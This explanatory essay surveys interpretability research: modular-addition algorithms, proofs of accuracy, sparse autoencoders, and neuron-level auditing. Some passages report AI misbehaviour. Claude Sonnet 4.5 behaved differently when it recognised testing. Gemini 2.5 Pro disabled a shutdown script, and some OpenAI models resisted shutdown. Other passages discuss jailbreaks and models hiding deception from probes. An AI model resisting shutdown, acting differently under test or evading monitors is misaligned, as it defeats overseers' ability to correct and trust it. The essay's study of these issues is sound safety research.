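Researchers are still studying why training finds sines and cosines. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find these waves just because a network can represent the task with them, and tries to derive them from statistics of the training data.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks", but their account left one step unexplained. They showed that the neurons' outputs contain the right products of sines and cosines, but not how neurons that can only add and apply ReLU produce those products.

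It was also unclear whether the account held for other networks trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59 and found a second algorithm in those whose attention was fixed instead of learned. They named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the second one the Pizza.

A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two input points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network can identify the answer by working out which line, or slice of pizza, the midpoint is in. This is easier for a network without learned attention, because it requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute, rather than multiplication. The score becomes:

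|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the modulus 7 example it is 0.62 at frequency 1, so the right answer scores 0.62 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.39. The numbers 2 and 6 also add up to 1, but they sit almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the scores shrink to 0.22 and 0.14. Pizza networks are prone to errors on such pairs, so they also need frequencies at which those pairs are not nearly opposite.

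Zhong and colleagues tested this by isolating one circle at a time in a network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network was 33 per cent accurate with one circle and 91 per cent accurate with three. A network with learned attention reached 100 per cent with three. Some other networks did not arrange the numbers in circles.

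These results made it less likely that an explanation of one network would apply to another. Small changes in a network's width or attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and many networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the missing step for Pizza networks. Each neuron's incoming wave has its own offset, φ, and its outgoing wave has twice that offset. If there were infinitely many neurons with offsets spread evenly round the circle, their total contribution to the score of c would be an integral with an exact value:

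∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. A real network has a few hundred neurons, and each acts like one of the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. They could also put an upper limit on the estimate's error from the weights alone, without running the neurons on every input.

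### One algorithm or several

Two papers from 2025 argue that the variety is superficial. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published and examined the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed the same flat disc of midpoints, the supposed signature of the Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity. The team concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

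This need not contradict what Zhong and colleagues measured. Their evidence for the Clock was mostly that the final scores barely depended on the distance between the inputs. A network could produce such scores by starting with midpoints and correcting for the distance later. Yip and colleagues found such a correction in Pizza networks, which use extra waves at twice each main frequency to help with nearly opposite pairs. Even so, two careful teams examined the same published network and disagreed about which algorithm it runs.

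McCracken and colleagues propose one abstract algorithm for all of these networks, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number below 91 from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13, because 91 = 7 × 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In their account, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The groups are only approximate, so the method works even for a prime modulus such as 113. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention.

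They could not explain why a network with a trainable embedding learns only a handful of frequencies, while a one-layer network without such an embedding learns all of them. A more abstract description also fits more networks partly because it leaves out more. For example, the remainder account omits that a Pizza network does poorly on opposite pairs, which someone checking that network would want to know.

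Work on related tasks gives another reason for caution, because it shows that an explanation can pass a respectable set of tests and still be wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for modulus 113 and extended the algorithm to other mathematical groups, including groups of permutations (ways of reordering a list). McCracken and colleagues report that another team later reverse engineered permutation networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

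### From an explanation to a proof

One response is to demand a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Each transformer has one attention head and no neurons. It reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest.

The head gives a number about 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 50, 48, 48 and 48, the 50 gets 3.44² ≈ 11.8 times as much attention as each 48, or about 80 per cent of the total. If the other three numbers are 49s, the 50's share drops to 53 per cent, so inputs are harder when other numbers are close to the largest.

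There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent over 151 trained networks. The explanation makes shorter proofs possible. Gross and colleagues showed that if a network of this design is right on certain simplified inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from them. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so the proof can assume the worst order each time. This cuts the work to about 34 million operations and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95 per cent. Using more of the explanation reduced the work to about 2 million operations, but lowered the guarantee to 70 per cent.

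A proof of this kind assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so a vague or mistaken explanation gives a weak guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for scoring explanations on both accuracy and simplicity. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

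The result is modest evidence of safety. The proof guarantees only average accuracy, so the network could behave in any way on the remaining 5 per cent of inputs. For a network this small, running every input is also practical and gives the exact accuracy. The method would be most useful for networks with too many possible inputs to test.

### From a network to a program

Another way to make an explanation checkable is to turn the network into ordinary code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their system, MIPS, works as follows:

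1. It searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, for example by rounding weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. It checks whether the hidden states fall into tight clusters or onto a grid, and labels them with bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce each step, and writes them out as a Python program.

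A network trained to add binary numbers, for instance, had hidden states in four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to output and the digit to carry. MIPS turned the network into code that uses the carrying method children learn at school. Michaud and colleagues then used a program verifier to prove that the code correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which no finite set of tests could establish.

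MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 when it had to write a program from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo's score is now out of date, but MIPS also differs in deriving its program from the network itself. A program that a language model writes from examples may do the same task in a different way from the network.

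MIPS produced a correct program for a running sum modulo 3 but not for any modulus from 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that a network could learn perfectly, so each failure occurred in extracting the program. Sometimes the hidden states were too noisy to label exactly, and sometimes the network stored information as continuous quantities that didn't correspond to bits or whole numbers.

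### What stands in the way of larger networks

Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that their measures worked only for small networks on one task. They also had an exact mathematical definition of modular addition, and once they noticed repeating waves in the weights, they could use trigonometry to work out what to look for next. An auditor of a language model lacks this advantage because nobody has a comparable formula for honesty or for giving good advice.

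The main technical obstacle to proofs is that small errors compound. When Gross and colleagues replaced several of their network's weight tables with simplified versions, each replacement was nearly exact. But a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst way, and the resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds a new error of 0.01. After ten layers, the proof has to allow for an error of 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

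Until 2026, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) made some progress on reducing this work. It gives a general method based on crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that describe several layers with one shared set of features. The method treats each neuron as if a single feature controlled it and counts the influence of all other features as error. In a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30 per cent of the total feature input to an average neuron. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

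Errors still compound. The recipe gave a meaningful guarantee for a single block of neurons in that model, but not for the whole model. In their survey, Barez and colleagues still list scaling and incomplete explanations among the field's open problems. Nobody has yet explained a large language model as fully as the network that adds modulo 113.

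## Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders and its change of course

For models far larger than the modular addition network, researchers placed much of their hope in sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who had reverse engineered that network, later ran the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and published a large set of them, Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 language models. It hoped they would turn any activation into a readable list of concepts. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported that a simple linear probe had outperformed sparse autoencoders on a practical task.

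Smith and colleagues ran the test because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an autoencoder's features with. Researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a given number of active features, but it was unclear what practical use a slightly smaller error would have. The team reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should make some present-day task easier.

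### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to tell from a model's activations whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some users attach a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past a model's safety training. The request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak made the model comply.

Smith and colleagues cared most about prompts unlike those in the training data, because they expected autoencoders to do best there. A linear probe can use every number in a layer, so it may pick up spurious correlations, patterns that happen to separate the training examples but don't hold elsewhere. They thought a probe limited to a few readable features would have to rely on concepts such as danger or violence, which should carry over to new prompts.

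| | Familiar prompts (training and first test) | Unfamiliar prompts (second test) |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), alarming but harmless prompts that models often refuse, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including two role-play prompts and a computer-generated string of text | Two others taken from public collections |
| Rewordings that make a request harmless | "How many words are in this text?"; "ignore this numbered instruction" | "Repeat this in capitals"; "list synonyms for the key words" |

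A request to count the words in a dangerous instruction is harmless, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting alarming words. The team used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for the first test and 3,850 for the second.

All the probes read layer 20 of a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion weights. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used the single best autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe could fit the training data and do well on familiar prompts, but it did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

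The team also checked whether the training data had put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. The Gemma Scope autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text, not on the model's own chat replies, so the team trained them further on chats. This closed only about half of the gap.

The autoencoders did help the team find faults in the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

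Other groups got similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoder probes with simpler methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They included conditions they thought would favour autoencoders, such as very few examples or many wrong labels. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers wrote that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a good simple method. They could also find faults in datasets without using an autoencoder, by reading the passages that most strongly activated a linear probe.

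Anthropic researchers did find a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues gained little from this method, perhaps because their model gathered the relevant information at the end of the prompt.

### Why the autoencoders lagged

An autoencoder cannot add information to the activations it rebuilds, and in practice it loses some. Smith and colleagues measured the loss by training a linear probe on the rebuilt activations. On familiar prompts, the probe's score fell by only about 0.002. On unfamiliar prompts, it fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and 0.039 with the retrained ones. The larger drop, from 0.999 to about 0.95, means the probe would rank about one pair of prompts in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 without an autoencoder.

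Researchers have tried to train autoencoders that lose less of the information a probe needs. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that penalises distortion of linear readouts. In GPT-2 small, an older language model, the researchers looked for a setting that would cut this distortion by at least 10 per cent while keeping reconstruction error within 1 per cent of its usual value. They warn that the added term does not gather a concept into a few features, so it may not help a probe that reads only a few.

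Sparse autoencoders are especially likely to miss rare features, which might be the ones a safety auditor cares about most. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four leading autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the best recovered 43 per cent, nearly all of them common.

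The sparsity penalty can also distort the features an autoencoder finds. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" already includes that information. Researchers call this absorption, and the loss function explains why it happens. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length one, p and c, so that the word "short" produces p + c. An autoencoder with those two directions in its dictionary must activate each at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If it instead points the "short" feature halfway between them, along (p + c)/√2, that feature alone can reconstruct p + c with an activation of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the dictionary in which "starts with S" misses some words starting with S.

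A larger dictionary may also split a feature into narrower ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of "bank", which might usefully split into "investment bank" and "river bank", or might break into fragments that respond to particular wordings. After a split, a probe that uses only one feature covers only part of the concept.

Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starting weights, often fewer than half of the features match. Common, clear features tend to reappear more often than rare ones. Mathematicians can guarantee a unique answer when the dictionary's directions are close to perpendicular, but superposition uses too many directions for them all to be close enough. This is also why pure red had two exact reconstructions in the colour example.

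Smith and colleagues could not say how much each of these faults contributed to their result. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a probe limited to a few features would fail even with a perfect dictionary. A probe can also use features for accidental patterns as easily as features for meaningful ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how useful autoencoders are than of what is wrong with them. The team decided to put less work into autoencoders but keep them as a tool.

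### Judging research by what it lets people do

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up near-complete reverse engineering as its aim. The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress, and it listed several persistent obstacles. Autoencoders still left large errors, and these were not just noise, because larger autoencoders found new concepts in what smaller ones had left out. Models partly compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, so the behaviour researchers want to explain no longer happens in a single pass through the network.

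The team had also come to think that it had measured the wrong thing. It had spent months reducing reconstruction error without learning much about whether autoencoders could make models understandable, and had learned far more from tests such as the one on harmful requests. It now starts from a goal, called a North Star, that would matter for the safety of future AI. It then picks a proxy task, which it can measure on today's models, to track progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

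Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from autoencoders worked no better. Here the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress the difference in a current model. Nanda's team notes that the direction might itself contain concepts related to misalignment and so have caused the bad behaviour, but doubts that this happened.

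The team also starts with the simplest method that might work. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems, the team first read the model's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, and they investigated no further. The explanation did not cover every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown.

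A proxy task can test understanding as well as control. Researchers working with the team suspected that models trained to reason mainly learn when to use skills they already had, such as backtracking to correct a mistake. To test this, they had a base model, which had not been trained to reason, write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

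The team warns that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only to thoughts like "I should lie now" could do perfectly on a test and still miss a strategic liar. The team therefore recommends repeatedly asking how a method could succeed on the task without achieving the real goal.

### No guarantee against deception

Nanda used to accept the argument that interpretability offers a path to reliable safeguards because a deceptive model can fake its answers much more easily than its internal workings. He now thinks people who argue this hold tests of behaviour to a higher standard than interpretability can meet. Interpretability tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers can't easily tell how much the tools have missed without a known right answer to check against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their clearer structure.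 Nanda guesses that deception would be part of the clearer structure, but he can't be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them.

A researcher who finds a mechanism for deceiving users has learned something important, but one who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda said that even "mediumly reliably" finding deceptive AI would be incredibly helpful, and that people shouldn't expect more of any single method. He had come to expect a high chance of a medium benefit rather than a low chance of an enormous one.

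He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards so that each catches some of what the others miss. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20 per cent of deceptive models and a probe misses 30 per cent. If their failures are independent, only 6 per cent of deceptive models escape both. If the probe misses every model that the test misses, 20 per cent escape both and the probe adds nothing. An internal check can therefore be useful even if it is less accurate than a behavioural one, as long as it catches some models that the behavioural one misses.

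### The case for understanding more

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original aim a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives scattered clues and can mislead. With a proper debugger, the programmer often sees at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao also argued that people who know why a fix works can tell which changes would break it, whereas a fix that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on a future model.

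Nanda's team had worried that ambitious work lacks feedback. Gao replied that it has demanding measures. For example, researchers can replace a model's real activations with the values that their explanations predict and see how much performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest such measures, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. Gao's group had found circuits made of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. In 2022, a circuit for a roughly equally complex behaviour had needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. But Gao's group found its circuits in new models trained to be easy to interpret, and Nanda's team saw no sign that such training would become cheap enough for the largest models.

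A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the aim was attainable, because answering even one question with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter asked what would separate the ambitious side from the pragmatic side if it settled for explanations that are only more reliable. Another commenter answered that developers who train or select models using a partial signal favor models whose problems that signal doesn't detect, whereas a deeper explanation might let developers correct the cause of those problems.

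Critics also object to proxy tasks as a way of choosing research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability projects require extra resources but compete against methods that ignore a model's internals, so the projects that survive are those that outperform these methods, whether or not they explain anything. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

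The objection has some merit. If prompting solves a task, that task did not require understanding the model's internals, but a later one might, and a field that had stopped building the tools would be unprepared for it. But the objection does not support the claim that Smith and colleagues tested. They had predicted that readable features would generalise better, and on their task those features generalised worse.

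In a more specific defense of autoencoders, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) points out that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance, such as detecting harmful intent or making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. For these tasks, the researcher can collect examples and train a probe, or ask the model. Autoencoders have succeeded when the researcher is looking for an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on news headlines. They supply a list of candidates, so the researcher doesn't have to think of them first.

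Nanda's team largely agrees, and one group of auditors used autoencoders to find an objective that other researchers had planted in a model. The advantage is smaller when labelled examples exist, since Kantamneni and colleagues could then find unexpected patterns with a linear probe. But auditors have no labelled examples of a problem that nobody has imagined, and Olah originally wanted interpretability for this situation.

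### Autoencoders against random baselines

By 2026 researchers were also questioning the scores that had made autoencoders look successful. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they set an important part at random and wholly or partly prevented training from changing it. The altered versions scored nearly as well or slightly better, though they should have done much worse if the usual scores measured how well an autoencoder had learned a model's features. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, on how well a language model could describe their features, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone.

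Some of these close results came from the mildest restriction, which let each dictionary direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random start. That leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With directions fixed completely at random, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58, compared with 0.85 for a normal autoencoder, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. In one comparison, though, completely random directions matched trained ones at detecting concepts from single features, with both scoring 0.70. In a dictionary of more than 73,000 features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

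*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) supports that reading. It repeated standard evaluations with different random seeds and checked the scores against artificial data with known features. Most measures were noisier and worse at distinguishing good autoencoders from bad ones than the field had assumed. The most reliable was a version of concept detection with 113 datasets instead of the usual five. Korznikov and colleagues had used five kinds of concept, so a larger suite might reveal differences that theirs missed.

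Researchers still disagree about what interpretability should aim for. A survey by Barez and colleagues rates ambitious interpretability high on robustness to deception and low on scalability, and pragmatic interpretability medium on robustness and high on scalability. The high robustness rating describes what complete explanations would offer if researchers had them, because ambitious results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. Other work from 2026 claims that a language model's ordinary neurons can be understood without an autoencoder, which calls the argument about dictionaries into question.

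## Reading a large language model neuron by neuron

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they thought a network's own neurons were too tangled to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, whom Olah credits with the term microscope AI, argued that they had been wrong. Cammarata had helped establish the earlier view while at OpenAI and now works at the AI start-up Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal working hypothesis, he claims that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

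OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who praised the essay, according to Landymore's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026). OpenAI has also talked with Goodfire about acquiring or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, so Goodfire has a commercial interest in how people receive the idea.

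### Rereading the early evidence

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 lists other things that activate it, including pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat (*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*). Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

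Cammarata blames the original misreading partly on the tools. To see what a neuron detects, researchers let an algorithm adjust an image to maximize the neuron's activation. InceptionV1's training pictures included many cats and dogs, so the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron was responding to something else. Cammarata's team made the algorithm activate the neuron more like real pictures do, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron.

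The other famous example gave superposition its name. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 that fed into neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network stored the car signal across the dog neurons to save space, and that later neurons would read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. According to 雷峰网, his team traced and ablated the connections and found that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical things facing the camera, including cars seen from the front. The signal then continues to the circuits that classify cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that fits the original description.

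InceptionV1's last layer had seemed even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with architectural changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron detected many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

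He also tried to force superposition by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, this one should have done so. 雷峰网 reports that all ten neurons were instead readable but broad. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

These results remove much of the early evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but they don't contradict the experiments on toy models. Elhage and colleagues trained their tiny networks to reproduce five unrelated features separately, so merging two features always increased the error. An image classifier only has to label what is in the picture, which it can often do with coarser features.

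The dispute is also limited to neurons. All the neurons in a transformer write to the same running list of activations, which has a few thousand entries in a large model. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has about 1.3 million neurons, so the directions they write can't all be perpendicular. Neurons can be readable even if what they write to that list overlaps a great deal.

### How a neuron acquires several meanings

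Cammarata thinks most of the many neurons that respond to puzzling mixtures of inputs come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning, extends to related ones, and then extends from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final neuron would find no obvious connection between the pair of letters and the phrase.

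This matters for auditing because superposition would make a neuron's combination of meanings nearly arbitrary, whereas if Cammarata is right, knowing one meaning gives a clue to the others.

The danger is that people can connect almost any two things by a chain of short steps. 雷峰网 describes an image neuron that first responded to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone could probably invent an equally plausible route from rapeseed to school buses. Researchers can test the hypothesis, though, because it predicts that the intermediate meanings appear during training before the distant ones. If "do it yourself" had activated the neuron before "diy" did, the proposed history would be wrong. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least interpretable neurons he could find when he retrained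 InceptionV1's original design.

### Counting readable neurons in Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. He estimates that about 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

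A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron computes two numbers, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them to get its activation. The gate works roughly like ReLU and is close to zero most of the time, but the up value can be positive or negative. If the gate is 3, up values of 2 and −2 give activations of 6 and −6, and the neuron may respond to different things in the two cases.

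The essay contrasts these figures with two from 2023. Anthropic researchers examined a small one-layer language model, and its median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to describe neurons and found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

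The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent reflects changes in the models, the tools and the unit of counting, as well as progress in understanding. The 2023 projects counted whole neurons, while the Qwen audit counts each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. A neuron that detects one thing at its positive pole and something unrelated at its negative pole therefore counts as two clean poles. If the poles were independent, 90 per cent of poles being clean would mean that about 81 per cent of neurons have one main job at each pole.

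The result also depends on how weak an activation the auditor counts. One neuron in the audit responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. An auditor who counts only strong activations finds one job, while one who also counts weak activations could find three. Cammarata says that including weak activations usually adds related meanings rather than unrelated ones. Tools can also make a neuron's jobs seem less related than they are. Cammarata's tool had given the *Titanic* neuron some "unrelated" jobs because it used only the preceding text, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

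He regards the percentages as a rough guide and included them partly because early reviewers wanted a number. No one outside Goodfire has published a replication of the 90 per cent figure yet.

### Strong activations and weak ones

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, many of the neurons belong to groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each piece of text.

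If weak activations mattered a great deal, descriptions based on strong ones would miss much of what the model does. To test this, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word would fall by about 6 per cent. This average increase in loss is small, but the increase on rare inputs could be larger.

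They then traced what activates each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one far more important than the others. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the first of these results on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token, a piece of text about as long as a word. In the four model families without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons needed still rose, because the larger models have so many more of them.

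| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's own model also looked less sparse when inneratom-ai counted an expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched, which is active for every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12 per cent.

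Explaining one particular answer may require far fewer neurons than these totals suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used this finding to build a method that traces circuits of neurons, estimating each neuron's influence from how quickly the output would change with its activation.

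### Agents as interpreters

At ten minutes per neuron, describing all 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model would take one person more than 100 years of full-time work. Cammarata's proposal therefore depends on AI agents doing most of the interpreting.

Earlier automated methods showed a language model the passages that most activated a neuron and asked for a description. Agents can also write new passages, switch the neuron off, trace its connections and revise the description when a prediction fails. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides this work among several agents. They first sort a neuron's activating passages by meaning, so that a neuron that responds to both causation and prepositions gets two descriptions. They then repeatedly refine each description.

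Tigges and colleagues tested their agents' descriptions by giving them to a separate judge model in three ways:

1. The judge predicted whether a neuron would activate in a given passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. The judge estimated the neuron's activation word by word where it was strongly active. Putting these estimates in place of the real values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
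3. The judge wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text makes the first test easy. A description that says "Colorado" will do well against random passages without showing whether the neuron also responds to Utah, and omitting tornadoes would rarely lower its score. The third test is more impressive because the judge has to apply the description beyond the examples. The second comes closest to the measure Leo Gao proposed for ambitious interpretability, but it replaces one neuron at a time. If researchers replaced thousands at once, small errors could add up, as they did in the proofs about small transformers.

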